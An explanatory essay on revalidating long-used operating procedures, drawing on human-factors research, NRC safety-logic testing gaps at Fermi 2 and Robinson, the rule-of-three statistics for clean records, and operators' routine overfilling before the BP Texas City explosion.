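# Revalidating long-used operating procedures against how work is actually done

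## What a procedure's clean record does and does not show

A procedure is a written sequence of steps for a recurring task, such as a pilot's checklist, a hospital's protocol for giving drugs, or a runbook, which gives instructions for operating, releasing or recovering a computer system. Many procedures stay in use for years, and people come to trust them because nothing has gone wrong. Revalidating a procedure means checking it again, against the current system and the way people now do the work, without waiting for an accident.

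The mismatch can be obvious. CHIRP Maritime, a British programme that collects confidential safety reports from seafarers, published an account of a safety audit that the captain of a large private yacht had requested during a delivery voyage. According to SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report*, the yacht's manuals were extensive and professionally presented, but some procedures referred to an ECDIS, an electronic chart display used for navigation, which the yacht did not have. Several documents looked as though someone had generated them with AI tools without properly checking them against the vessel.

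Anyone who took the manual to the bridge could have found that fault, but ordinary sailing would not have revealed some of the others. A life raft can be rigged to float free if the ship sinks, using a release unit triggered by water pressure. Nobody had rigged this yacht's rafts that way, and the release units had expired. Neither problem would have had any effect unless the yacht sank. Similarly, a latent error in a procedure has no visible effect until a particular condition arises.

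### Checking the page and checking the work

Verification, which is easily confused with validation, checks whether a procedure is correct on paper, against the system's design and the rules that apply to it. Validation checks whether the intended users can carry it out in realistic conditions and get the intended result. The ECDIS instructions fail verification. A different procedure might name the right valve, in the right order, and still fail validation because the night-shift operator cannot reach the valve in the time allowed. Revalidation repeats validation on a procedure already in use, and it usually has to include verification too, because the design may have changed.

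Validation compares what safety researchers call work-as-imagined and work-as-done. Erik Hollnagel (2017), in *Can we ever imagine how work is done?*, defines work-as-imagined as the assumptions, explicit or not, that people hold about how they or others should do a task. Work-as-done is how people actually do it, on one occasion or routinely. He traces the distinction to French ergonomics in the 1950s. When people plan their own day, the two rarely differ for long, because they notice the mismatch and adjust. The mismatch becomes a problem when one person plans for another. Procedure writers typically work away from the workplace and without up-to-date knowledge of what happens there, and they get little feedback.

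Hollnagel adds that whoever imagines the work also has to imagine the world in which it takes place, which he calls the "World-as-Imagined". In practice, this is a set of preconditions, facts that must hold before a step is safe or meaningful, such as "this machine has no internet access". The writer of an old procedure may never have written them down, because they were obvious at the time.

From this he concludes that nobody can prescribe work precisely, even in principle, and that managers should treat the gap between prescribed and actual work as information about the work. He allows that chip and drug manufacturers come close to full control, at considerable cost, so the claim is stronger for some industries than for others. Even when a computer executes a script exactly as written, the programmer may have been wrong about the conditions in which it runs.

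Steven Shorrock, a human factors specialist at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, distinguishes four kinds of work: work-as-imagined, work-as-prescribed (the written rule), work-as-disclosed (what people tell others they do) and work-as-done. The four overlap only in part. HindSight's *More Views from Elsewhere* (2017), a collection of short accounts by clinicians, includes an example from the surgeon Craig McIlhenny that involves all four. When a hospital buys a new surgical laser, a laser protection supervisor from a distant site writes the safety policy, and nobody updates it afterwards. The theatre team works around the policy where it is impractical. When the supervisor visits, the team assures him or her that everyone follows the rules to the letter, so the supervisor's picture of the work does not change. If an accident happens, the hospital holds the team to the defunct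 policy.

That is one surgeon's description, and it shows only that such things happen. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, a study of how staff at a veterinary hospital give drugs by infusion, offers something closer to a measurement. The hospital's written procedures set out seven tasks. The researchers' model of the actual work had 43 functions, some of which ran at the same time or spread across several phases. Not all of the 36 extra functions are missing steps, because the method includes background functions that no sensible author would put in a procedure, and a longer document might well be worse. The figures still give an idea of how much staff add to the written procedures.

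### Four gaps

When a procedure does not match the work, at least four different things may have happened, and they need different responses.

The procedure may have been wrong from the start. The yacht's ECDIS instructions probably belong here, unless an earlier owner had removed the equipment.

The system may also have changed while the text stayed the same. Carl Horsley, an intensive care doctor writing in HindSight's collection, reports that 28% of the 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines in his organisution were out of date, or roughly 610 documents. A review date, whether lapsed or current, does not prove that a document is right or wrong. It may be more telling that people had opened nearly 19% of the documents fewer than five times in total, counting the authors' own views. Those procedures have a clean record because hardly anyone has used them.

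In other cases the practice changed. *When procedures meet practice in community pharmacies*, an interview study of pharmacists and support staff, found people under pressure to conform to "the way we do things around here", whether or not it matched the written procedure. Branches of the same company ended up working differently, although the company had written its procedures to make them work alike. Such departures, called adaptations, can be harmful, harmless or protective. Whether the organisation should then correct the practice or the procedure is a separate dispute, which chemical plants have had to face in detail.

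Lastly, somebody may have recorded a step that nobody carried out. This gap is the worst of the four because it spoils the evidence needed to find the others. If staff tick boxes out of habit, a manager can't tell from completed forms whether they did the steps.

Comparing the text with the current design can expose an original mistake or an unrecorded change to the system, but not whether people have stopped following the text or whether a signature is false. Checking the first requires watching the work, and checking the second requires evidence other than the signature. Misdiagnosing the problem can also lead to the wrong remedy. *Safety analysis over time* (Vincent, Carthey and colleagues, 2017) discusses a review by Kellogg and colleagues of 302 analyses of hospital incidents. The most common recommendations were more training and the reinforcement of existing policy. Vincent and colleagues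 doubt that either would have had much effect, and the same types of event kept recurring in the same organisation. More training is reasonable when people have drifted away from a sound procedure, but if the procedure itself is at fault, training makes staff follow a bad instruction more faithfully. The figures they cite do not separate these two situations, but their proposal that investigators ask whether a process is workable, as well as who deviated from it, fits both.

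### Why success hides the error

The simplest reason a flawed procedure can have a clean record is that the triggering condition has not arisen, as with the life rafts. Sometimes the trigger is a combination of weaknesses. CHIRP's *When ‘Routine’ Becomes Risky* (2026) mentions a navigation audit, graded "medium risk", that had found several missing defences, which together pointed to something far more serious. An accident that requires several weaknesses at once is rarer than any one of them, so a record of ordinary days is unlikely to show it.

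Skilled people also compensate silently when a procedure doesn't fit the situation. Hollnagel (2017) argues in a set of slides that people's adjustments to circumstances are why work is safe and effective, and also why it sometimes goes wrong. In HindSight's collection, the anaesthetist Alistair Hellewell describes treating a patient who arrives with a ruptured aortic aneurysm. The standard operating procedures suit planned surgery, so the team has to streamline them to get the patient to theatre alive. Often nobody notes the departure if the patient does well, but the investigation may end with a reprimand for it if the patient does badly. An organisation that learns this way learns about adaptations almost entirely from cases that ended badly, and its successes look like evidence that the written steps work.

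Some checks do not test the thing they certify. An inspector who asked whether the yacht had emergency procedures would have seen a well-presented set of manuals, but the crew had held no emergency drills before the audit. The laser supervisor's site visit has the same weakness, because it tests what the team is willing to say.

The remaining reason is that nobody compares the outcome with the intent. Ken Spearpoint, a consultant nurse, gives an example in the same collection. Observational data from resuscitations show that practitioners, usually anaesthetists, almost always push too much air or oxygen into the patient's lungs. International guidelines have repeatedly warned against this, training is widespread, and the anaesthetists can explain clearly why it is harmful. But they don't know they are doing it at the time and don't usually recognise it afterwards, so it came to light only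 through measurement. Shorrock (2019) makes the point more generally in *Procedures and the Varieties of Human Work*. Organisations investigate accidents in depth and generally ignore routine performance, yet he puts accidents in commercial aviation at less than one in a million. Almost everything people do with a procedure therefore goes unstudied.

### Practical drift and the normalisation of deviance

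So far success has only failed to reveal a problem. Two well-known studies of disasters describe how it can also make one worse.

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. An airborne control aircraft was responsible for both flights. Lieutenant Colonel Snook's explanation in *Friendly Fire* (2000) centres on practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". People find a way of working that suits their local conditions, and it comes to be accepted as legitimate as they repeat it without an accident. Each uneventful day gives them a little more reason to continue, while the written procedure remains in force but no longer describes what they do.

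The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the concept of the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. For years before the accident, hot gas had been eroding the O-rings, the seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Her *System Effects* compares this with the loss of the shuttle Columbia 17 years later, which followed a similarly long history of foam debris striking the vehicle. She describes three kinds of signal that capable engineers did not read as warnings. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and the engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed so unusual that nobody expected them again. Others came so often that the pattern began to look like normal operation. Each safe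 return strengthened the belief that the flaws did not threaten the flight.

Vaughan applies the phrase "normalization of deviance" mainly to hardware that deviated from the performance its designers had expected. NASA's staff believed that they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the rules. People often use the phrase instead for rule-breaking that has become a habit, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* comes close to this when it describes departures from safety protocols becoming ingrained. In practical drift, behaviour moves away from a fixed written standard, whereas at NASA the standard of acceptable damage itself moved. An auditor looking only for violations would probably have missed this change.

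A formal review missed it as well. NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four tiers and was adversarial by design and open to all. But the upper tiers depended on the project groups for their engineering evidence, so they ratified the groups' conclusion that the anomalies were safe to fly with. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, although nobody was hiding anything and everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings and the foam. A revalidation team that works only from the reports of the people who run the procedure would depend on their evidence in much the same way.

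### How much a run of successes is worth

It is possible to put a number on the evidence in a clean record. Suppose that each run of a procedure fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is then

(1 − p)^n

The larger p is, the more surprising an unbroken streak becomes. Take "surprising" to mean a chance of 5%, and find the value of p at which the streak reaches that point:

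(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three says that after n runs without a failure, 3/n is an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. The confidence level means that if the true rate were higher than the limit, n runs without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty, not that the procedure is 95% likely to be sound.

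A team that has run a procedure every week for ten years without a failure has 520 clean runs. That is decent evidence, but it is still consistent with a failure rate of about 0.6% (3/520), or roughly one failure in every 175 runs. Shorter records are much weaker evidence than they seem. Vaughan notes that before Challenger, 24 launches without a failure had strengthened NASA leaders' belief that the shuttle was ready for routine operation. But 24 successes cannot exclude a failure rate of nearly 12%.

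The 0.6% limit assumes that every run has the same p, but a latent error gives a procedure two failure rates, one for ordinary runs and another for runs in which the triggering condition holds. Suppose the condition occurs once in 1,000 runs on average, and the procedure fails every time it does. The overall failure rate is 0.1%, well under the limit. The chance that the condition has never occurred in 520 runs is 0.999^520, or 59%, so the team would more likely than not have a perfect ten-year record despite the latent error.

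| Runs without failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 condition has never occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (yearly for 20 years) | 14% | 98% |
| 40 (quarterly for 10 years) | 7.2% | 96% |
| 520 (weekly for 10 years) | 0.57% | 59% |
| 3,650 (daily for 10 years) | 0.08% | 3% |

*Limits from the exact equation; for small n the shortcut 3/n comes out slightly higher.*

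The limit in the middle column holds only for the mix of conditions in those runs. To bound the failure rate under the triggering condition, one has to count only the runs in which that condition held. If there were none, n is zero and there is no bound, however many other runs there were. Conditions also tend to cluster, so a long record may cover few of them. A hundred launches in mild weather would have given no bound on the failure rate in the cold, which engineers warned about before Challenger's last flight.

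The other ways in which success misleads also affect this calculation. If engineers replaced half of the system two years ago, only the 104 weekly runs since then tested the present system, and the limit rises from 0.6% to nearly 3%. If experienced operators quietly rescue nine failures out of ten, the 0.6% applies only to visible failures, and the procedure itself could be failing in almost 6% of runs. If some of the recorded runs never took place, n is unknown. These corrections are easy to make, but somebody has to find out when the system changed, what the operators do and which records to believe, because a tally of successes doesn't include that information.

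A team that waits for a one-in-1,000 condition to arise needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, which takes 58 years at one run a week. The usual alternative is to create the condition in a test. Each test adds one to the number of runs under that condition, provided that it exposes the part of the system that has to respond to the condition.

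## Nuclear safety tests that passed without testing the whole circuit

Much of a nuclear power plant's safety equipment stands idle until something goes wrong, so the plant's technical specifications, which set the conditions for running it, require staff to test that equipment regularly. Staff routinely create emergency conditions in these surveillance tests. Between 1988 and 1995, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, repeatedly learned of tests that had passed without exercising the whole circuit they were supposed to check.

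### How two sound tests can miss a wire

These safety circuits start emergency equipment or shut down the reactor when a sensor detects trouble. In a hypothetical circuit that starts a cooling pump, low pressure closes one contact and low water level closes another. Either contact alone switches on a relay in an instrument cabinet. A wire carries the signal from the cabinet to a second relay in another room, which closes the circuit breaker that powers the pump.

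Staff often test such a circuit in pieces. Different departments may look after its two ends, and a complete test means starting large machines in a working plant, which has its own dangers. *Human Performance Characterization in the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gertman, Hallbert and Prawdzik, 2002) analysed events including one at the Haddam Neck plant in 1993, when logic tests led to a total loss of power from the grid.

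Instrument technicians simulate low pressure and low water, and check that the cabinet relay switches on. On another day, electricians apply a voltage to the relay in the other room and check that the pump starts. Both tests pass, but neither sends a current through the wire between the rooms, so both would still pass if that wire were cut.

The remedy is overlap testing, in which each test begins upstream of where the previous one ended. If the electricians started from the cabinet relay, their test would include the wire, and the pump would not start if the wire were broken.

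Overlap doesn't deal with every gap. The technicians in the example simulate both signals at once, so their test passes if either contact works. Suppose each contact independently has a 1% chance of being broken. At least one is broken in about 2% of circuits (1 − 0.99²), but the test fails only when both are broken, which happens in 0.01% of circuits. The test would therefore miss 99.5% of the faulty ones.

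A circuit may also have to prevent something, such as the pump starting while the supply voltage is too low. To test this, somebody has to create the low voltage, try to start the pump and check that it doesn't start. In the rule of three, n is still zero for the wire and for the block on starting, however often staff have run tests that leave them out.

### Fermi 2

All of these gaps turned up at Detroit Edison's Fermi 2 plant in Michigan, according to the NRC's *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1996). The agency sent this document, better known as Generic Letter 96-01, to everyone with a licence or construction permit for a power reactor.

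On 15 July 1994, as part of a routine review of its surveillance procedures, the company was examining those for the pumps that remove residual heat, which the fuel keeps producing after the reactor shuts down. When the voltage on an emergency supply drops, the plant sheds load by disconnecting large machines so that they don't overload the diesel generators that take over. One set of procedures tested the electrical part of this arrangement and another tested the instruments and controls, but neither tested the conductors joining the two parts. The procedures also didn't check that a breaker would stay open while the voltage was too low.

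Further investigation found deficiencies in the equivalent procedures for the three other emergency supplies, and several more places where the tests did not overlap enough. On 9 September the company identified more deficiencies and widened its investigation. It then found that a diesel generator could start through several paths in the emergency cooling logic, and staff were not testing each path separately. In another test, emergency cooling water could start flowing either because the load sequencer had signalled for it or because the pressure in a different cooling system was low, so a technician who saw the water start could not tell which signal had worked.

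The company also found that some acceptance criteria allowed results outside the limits in the technical specifications. More overlap between tests would not have fixed this, because the criteria themselves were wrong. In a hypothetical case, if the specifications required a generator to start within 10 seconds but the test sheet allowed 12, a generator that took 11 seconds would pass the test despite violating the specifications.

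In October and November, more gaps emerged in the tests, including those for the reactor protection system, the core spray system and the panel for shutting down the reactor from outside the control room. Detroit Edison carried out the missing tests, reviewed similar procedures and trained the people who wrote and checked them. It also began making drawings to show where the tests overlapped. The NRC issued a notice of violation.

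A company that had only added the missing wire to its July test would have left nearly all of these faults in place. Whoever wrote one incomplete test had probably written others the same way, so the first gap was a good reason to check related tests.

### Why six notices had not been enough

The problem at Fermi 2 was already familiar to the NRC, which had sent five information notices about inadequate tests of this kind by the time of the July review. It sent a sixth while preparing the generic letter.

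| Date of notice | What plants had failed to test properly |
|---|---|
| October 1988 | Relay contacts in safety-related logic |
| March 1991 | Emergency diesel generators |
| May 1992 | Logic that responds to low voltage on emergency supplies |
| February 1993 | Contacts in the manual switches for safety injection and reactor trip |
| May 1993 | Systems that start emergency equipment automatically |
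| March 1995 | Logic circuits at Cooper, Fermi 2, Waterford 3, Grand Gulf and Arkansas Nuclear One |

Information notices are a weak way to get plants to act. In the earliest of these notices, *Inadequate Testing of Relay Contacts in Safety-Related Logic Systems* (1988), the NRC expected plants to consider whether the problem applied to them but required no specific action or written reply. A plant could also respond on paper without finding its own gaps. Smedley, the licensing manager of Consumers Power, told the NRC that the company would re-evaluate its documented responses to three earlier notices, including the 1988 one, and add a second level of critical review. Gertman and colleagues found the same weakness in a wider sample of 37 significant events at nuclear plants, where in 20% of cases the utility had failed to respond to an industry notice about defective equipment or a need to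 change working practices.

Some operators drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. In *Comments on Proposed Generic Letter on Testing of Safety Related Logic Circuits*, Terry (1995) argued on behalf of the Texas utility TU Electric that plants had found and reported most of the recent problems themselves. He saw the recurring reports as a sign that the industry was dealing with the matter, and he thought a complete review of all surveillance procedures would be expensive and unnecessary.

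Counting reports can't settle this, because the count rises both when there are more faults and when more people look for them. A thorough search at a plant whose owner expects to find little is more informative, and TU Electric's own plant, Comanche Peak, later provided one. An inspector praised its review as extensive and thorough, and the NRC (1998) reported that the review had identified over 500 safety-related contacts that staff had not tested adequately or at all. The company had noticed one group of problems, with the testing of lockout relays, in September 1995, a month after Terry's letter, but did not report them until March 1998.

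These 500 cases were gaps in testing rather than broken contacts, but they are still hard to reconcile with the claim that the industry already had the problem under control.

### Comparing the drawing with the tests

The generic letter was more specific than the notices. The NRC asked each plant to compare its electrical schematics and logic diagrams with its test procedures to make sure the tests covered every portion of the logic. It singled out parts that are easy to overlook, such as parallel paths, bypasses, circuits that inhibit an action, and interlocks, which allow an action only when some other condition holds. The request covered only the reactor protection system, the shedding and reloading of the diesel generators, and the logic that starts emergency equipment. A plant that found a gap was to change the procedure or argue for relaxing the requirement. This time the NRC required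 a written reply, under oath or affirmation.

A reviewer can do this by listing every element on the drawing and asking which test would fail if that element were broken. The list below does this for the invented pump circuit.

| Element on the drawing | Test that would fail if it were broken |
|---|---|
| Low-pressure contact | None, as long as the low-water contact works |
| Low-water contact | None, as long as the low-pressure contact works |
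| Relay in the instrument cabinet | Instrument test |
| Wire between the rooms | None |
| Second relay, breaker and pump | Electrical test |
| Block on starting at low voltage | None |

Starting from the drawing matters because someone who starts from the procedure and checks each step against the drawing may well conclude that every step is correct, without noticing that some steps are missing.

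The comparison goes out of date when the circuit changes. The NRC told plants that had already done the review to recheck any circuits they had modified since, and warned them not to rely on routine surveillance tests to confirm that a modification worked, presumably because those tests were written for the old circuit. In April 1996, Detroit Edison told the NRC that it had already completed the requested work while correcting problems it had found itself. But it also planned further reviews to keep the tests in line with the circuits, and *Completion of NRC Generic Letter 96-01 Actions* (Gipson, 1998) reported those complete in October 1998, more than four years after the first discovery.

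The comparison also depends on the drawings being accurate. At the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina, inspectors found 20 power supplies of a different type and lower voltage than the drawings showed. According to the NRC (1994), the discrepancy had apparently existed for more than 25 years. A reviewer who compared the plant's procedures with those drawings would have been checking them against the wrong power supplies. Elsewhere at Robinson, a drawing showed a valve as locked closed, but a procedure did not. The inspectors checked the valve and found that the drawing was right.

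### Whether the review was worth its cost

The NRC thought the incomplete tests had probably left out only very small portions of the circuits. In most cases, the affected circuits worked when plants tested them as the specifications required. The agency knew of no event in which one of the identified gaps had made a safety system unavailable when the plant needed it.

The absence of a failure in a real event is fairly weak evidence that the untested parts worked, since emergencies are rare and few of those parts can ever have been needed in one. The proper tests are better evidence because they exercised the suspect parts directly, and their results suggest that untested parts usually worked. The NRC was concerned about the exceptions, because a broken component that nobody tests can stay broken for a long time. Risk assessments had identified failure of the reactor protection system as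 a dominant contributor to possible core damage. Also, if automatic equipment did not start, operators would have to start it by hand during an accident, when they would be more likely to make a mistake.

The NRC estimated that responding to the letter would take an average of 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's working time. That would cost $120,000 at $60 an hour, a rate the industry used for a different requirement, as reported in Taylor's *Comparison of Costs of Generic Requirements Estimated by the NRC* (1996). Florida Power Corporation's *Comments on NRC Generic Letter 95-XX* (1995) put the cost of the review at more than $1,000,000 if a short schedule forced the company to hire contractors. The company expected this figure to fall significantly if it had time to use its existing staff, and the two estimates may not cover the same work.

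Nobody seems to have weighed the costs against the benefits before the NRC sent the letter. The agency's rules exempted it from a full analysis when it was only bringing plants into compliance with existing requirements, and Taylor acknowledged that it had generally not done quantitative analyses for its recent letters of this type. TU Electric thought the NRC was misusing the exemption, which was meant, in the company's view, for one plant at a time, not for a letter that also went to plants already in compliance.

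The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was divided. In *Proposed Final Generic Letter, "Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits"*, Seale (1995) told the agency's staff that the committee agreed the problem needed a comprehensive response but preferred to leave it to existing inspection programmes. Two members, Thomas Kress and William Shack, added that the requested actions were reasonable and that the NRC should issue the letter.

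Florida Power Corporation objected that looking for gaps could itself be dangerous. If staff found an untested component while the reactor was running, and the rules required them to presume it did not work, they might have to shut the plant down. The company considered a shutdown riskier than the untested component. It warned that many plants might therefore put off the review until the reactor was shut down for other reasons. Anyone planning a revalidation faces a version of this problem, so it helps to decide beforehand how to respond when the review finds a gap.

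The comparison seems worth making for equipment that has to work the first time somebody needs it. The main reason is Comanche Peak's result, and another is that six notices had not fixed the problem while the existing inspection programmes were running. The case for comparing every procedure in a plant would be much weaker, and the NRC did not ask for that. Florida Power Corporation preferred to do the review slowly and with the plant's own people, which also seems right. The company pointed out that employees who did the review would learn a great deal about the systems and maintain them better afterwards, whereas contractors would presumably take that knowledge with them.

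### Trying out procedures for emergencies

Comparing drawings with tests is a form of verification, but procedures that people carry out also need validation. A plant can validate everyday procedures by watching people work. Emergency operating procedures are harder to validate because crews may go a whole career without using some of them, so the plant has to validate them artificially.

There are three common ways to do this. In a table-top review, people who know the plant talk through the procedure together. In a walk-through, they take it to the equipment and go through each step without performing it. In a simulator exercise, a crew uses the procedure to handle a simulated accident in a copy of the control room.

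NRC inspectors applied versions of all three at Robinson in March 1994. They judged the emergency procedures generally adequate, but their report, which covers the power supplies described earlier, also lists many faults that the company's own checks had missed.

The right person could have found some of these errors at a desk. The procedure for a total loss of AC power required operators to switch a steam-driven pump to another source of water when its tank fell to 10%. The company's own report on coping with a blackout set the switch at 34%, because the pump could become inoperable below that level. Another procedure, for flooding inside the containment building, called for a sample of water from the sump. A chemistry specialist told the inspectors that this was impossible because the chemists could only draw that water from a different system. Nobody had required the chemistry department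 to review the procedure.

The walk-throughs exposed problems that are hard to see on paper. One step required operators to remove fuses, but the earlier steps did not include bringing fuse pullers. Another referred to a panel labelled "DG", which did not exist. Operators had to keep the water level in the spent fuel pit within a limit given to the nearest eighth of an inch, but the wall markings were two inches apart and obscured by boron residue. Radios did not work in one pump pit, so the job needed a second person to relay messages.

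The worst example may be the blackout procedure's instructions for starting a diesel generator from its own room. Signal interference could make portable radios unusable there, and the public address system would already have lost power. The control panel had no emergency lighting. If the generator did not start, the operator had to go out past a heavy fire door to open valves, come back to see whether it had started, and then leave again to close breakers. Anyone reading the steps in an office would probably have found them reasonable. Someone who walked through them with the lights on might still have missed the lighting problem, so people doing a walk-through have to ask at each step what else will have failed by then.

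The inspectors devised two accidents for the simulator and used the smallest crew that the rules allowed, with two more operators in the real plant to act out the jobs there. The crews did not follow the strategy in the procedures. In one exercise, they closed all the main steam valves before starting the diagnostic steps, and so lost their main means of removing heat. In the other, they left diesel generators running without adequate cooling for an extended period, although two alarms were lit for one of the generators. The plant accepted taking emergency steps out of sequence, taught it in training and allowed it in writing, on the grounds that the procedures were a "tool". A table-top review would have been unlikely to show the practical effects of doing so.

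Like the circuit tests, a simulator exercise can pass without testing the whole procedure. The inspectors watched the company validate a revised procedure for switching the emergency pumps to recirculated water, which operators have to do quickly. The company had revised the column of instructions for when an expected response did not occur, but the crew performed none of it. The exercise also lacked a full shift, which concealed a staffing problem. One step sent a single operator to do four things in separate places when all three of the operators usually available might still be busy with an earlier step. The water level fell to 6.87% before the crew took actions that were due at 9%, and the people running the validation did not notice that either.

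The company did have a validation programme. Its files contained the signatures of the people who had reviewed each revision, but no record of the scenarios they had used, who had been in the crew or what problems they had found, so the inspectors could not tell how thorough any review had been. The written guidance suggested that reviewers walk through the procedures but did not tell them to consider lighting, tools, staffing or communications, which many of the faults involved.

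An NRC team had found many of the same weaknesses at Robinson in 1989, including the inadequate validation and the missing requirement for walk-throughs in the plant. The company had still not resolved them five years later. By then, it had independently reviewed only one part of its emergency procedures, the numerical values at which operators must act. The March 1993 review found arithmetical errors and incorrect data. But the reviewers' comments were never classed as formal findings, so no one had to act on them, and after 12 months the company deleted them from its computer records, as its own rules required.

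## Chemical plant procedures and what operators do

At the Robinson nuclear plant, crews had their company's written permission when they took emergency steps out of order. At BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, operators had been starting up one unit differently from the written procedure for at least five years. Engineers and supervisors said afterwards that they had not known about this. On 23 March 2005, one of these start-ups ended in an explosion that killed 15 people and injured 180.

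Researchers who filmed workers at a petrochemical company found that the workers departed from the procedure in about a third of the steps but completed every task. An organisation that discovers such a gap therefore has to work out whether to change the procedure or the practice.

### The start-up on 23 March

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the accident in its final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The unit included a 170-foot tower that separated a liquid hydrocarbon called raffinate into a lighter and a heavier product. Operators read the tower's liquid level from a transmitter that covered only a five-foot span near the bottom and could not register anything above about nine feet.

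Under the procedure, operators were to fill the tower until the transmitter read 50%, or about 6.5 feet. They were then to set the outlet valve to automatic, so that heavy raffinate would flow to storage and the level would stay at 50%.

The night shift filled the tower to a reading of 99%, when the true level was about 13 feet. One high-level alarm sounded and stayed on for the rest of the start-up, but a second, independent alarm never sounded. The night shift then stopped filling, and the day shift resumed later that morning with the outlet valve closed. Raffinate flowed into the tower for about three hours, and almost none flowed out.

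| Time | Level shown to operators | Actual level, as CSB later worked out |
|---|---|---|
| 11.16 am | 8.65 feet (93%) | 67 feet |
| 11.50 am | 8.4 feet (88%) | 98 feet |
| 12.42 pm | 8 feet (80%) | 140 feet |
| 1.04 pm | 7.9 feet (78%) | 158 feet |

The transmitter was badly calibrated, so its reading fell while the tower filled. This did not alarm the operator at the control board, who expected the level to drop as the tower heated up.

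At 1.14 pm, liquid spilled over the top of the tower, forced open the relief valves and ran into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The liquid rose out of the stack in a geyser about 20 feet high. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near trailers beside the unit, and none of them was needed there for the start-up.

### Nineteen start-ups

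Operators routinely overfilled the tower during start-ups. The CSB examined computer records of the unit's 19 start-ups between April 2000 and the day of the accident. In 15 of them, the liquid rose above the transmitter's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. Operators also often controlled the outlet valve by hand instead of leaving it in automatic. The level and pressure both stayed within their limits in only one start-up. The day operator told investigators he could not recall seeing a level as low as 50%.

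Operators kept the level high because it swung sharply during start-ups, and if it fell too far, the flow from the tower to a furnace would stop. That could damage the furnace tubes or trigger a shutdown that ended the start-up. The alarm records fit their explanation, since the high-level alarm went off 65 times in the 19 start-ups and the low-level alarm only nine times.

The adaptation protected the plant only against the hazard that operators had met before. CSB concluded that they understood the danger of a low level but not of a high one. Once the liquid rose past the top of the transmitter's range, they had no ready way to tell how much was in the tower.

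By the calculation in the first section, 18 start-ups without an explosion cannot rule out a failure rate of 15%, though they may have seemed reassuring. On the day of the accident, the usual overfilling coincided with an interrupted start-up, a closed outlet and a misleading transmitter. In two of the earlier start-ups, both in 2003 or later, the pressure exceeded the relief valves' settings and probably sent vapour to the same drum, but nobody investigated either incident.

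In its final report, as described in EHS Today's *BP* (2005), BP treated its personnel's failure to follow established procedures as a critical factor. BP was probably right that following the start-up procedure would have prevented the explosion. The transmitter was still reading 78% ten minutes before the tower overflowed, so a valve in automatic mode, set to hold 50%, should have opened long before then.

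But the procedure had serious faults too. It did not deal with the swings in level that made operators afraid of losing the furnace. It had no instructions for stopping a start-up and resuming it on another shift, or for comparing the amount of liquid entering the tower with the amount leaving, which could have exposed the misleading level reading. Simply telling the crew to obey the procedure would have left them with the problem that had led them to depart from it.

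### What an annual signature can establish

Texas City's managers had certified the procedure every year as up to date and complete. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires employers to review operating procedures for processes that use highly hazardous chemicals "as often as necessary to assure that they reflect current operating practice" and to certify annually that the procedures are "current and accurate" (29 CFR 1910.119(f)(3); OSHA, 1994). EPA, the environmental regulator, has a parallel rule that requires the same annual certification from the owner or operator.

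An employer can certify a procedure without reviewing it that year. An industry group asked OSHA whether this was allowed if the procedures had been accurate at the start and the company managed changes effectively. OSHA said yes, as long as the employer determined that the procedures included all the managed changes and that no other changes had occurred.

That is reasonable for pipes and valves, because engineers normally have to file paperwork before altering them. It works less well for habits, since nobody files a change request when a crew gradually starts filling a tower higher. Somebody would have to look at how people did the work to know that "no other changes" had occurred, and that is a large part of a review.

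Even the written start-up procedure at Texas City was unreliable. BP's policy required a hazard analysis before anyone revised it, but managers let operators and supervisors add, remove and alter steps without one. The procedure also did not reflect that the settings of the tower's relief valves had been lowered from 70 pounds per square inch to just over 40.

A signature shows who took responsibility for a statement and when, so a regulator knows whom to question if the statement is false. But the signer may not have read the procedure, checked it against the equipment or watched anyone use it. The initials on the start-up procedure itself were no more reliable, since a supervisor signed for alarm checks that technicians had mostly not done.

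The certificate would have been more useful if it had listed the start-ups that the person who signed it had examined and the departures from the procedure found in each. BP's managers already had access to the records. A graph of the tower level in each start-up, with a line at 50%, would have shown that practice did not match the procedure, without anyone having to watch a start-up.

The graph would not have shown how to resolve a difference between procedure and practice, and the rule doesn't either. If "current operating practice" is the standard, a company could comply by rewriting the procedure to have operators fill the tower past the top of the transmitter's range. The procedure would then match the practice, but both would be dangerous. Revalidation therefore also has to compare the procedure and the practice with the hazards they are supposed to control.

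### A third of the steps

Most departures from procedures do not end in explosions, and investigating an explosion reveals little about those that don't. In *Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations*, Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar (2026) studied ordinary work instead. Fourteen experienced operators at two sites of one petrochemical company wore hard-hat cameras in 2019 while they loaded chemicals into rail cars and trucks. The videos covered 40 procedures and 1,422 steps.

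Three coders independently compared each step on video with the written instruction, using the Skip-Order-Action framework. They checked whether the worker had left the step out or added something to it (skip), done it out of sequence (order), or done it with a different method or tool (action). They counted a step as matching the procedure only if it had none of these deviations.

The coders found some departure in 32.9% of the steps, or about 468 of them. Changes of order were the most common, at roughly 15% of all steps, followed by changes of action at 10% and skips at 8%. The "skip" figure is hard to interpret because it combines omitted steps with extra ones, which may have opposite effects on safety.

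All three coders initially agreed on 75% of the steps and settled the other 355 or so by discussion. That is not many fewer than the 468 steps they eventually counted as departures, so another team might have arrived at a noticeably different figure.

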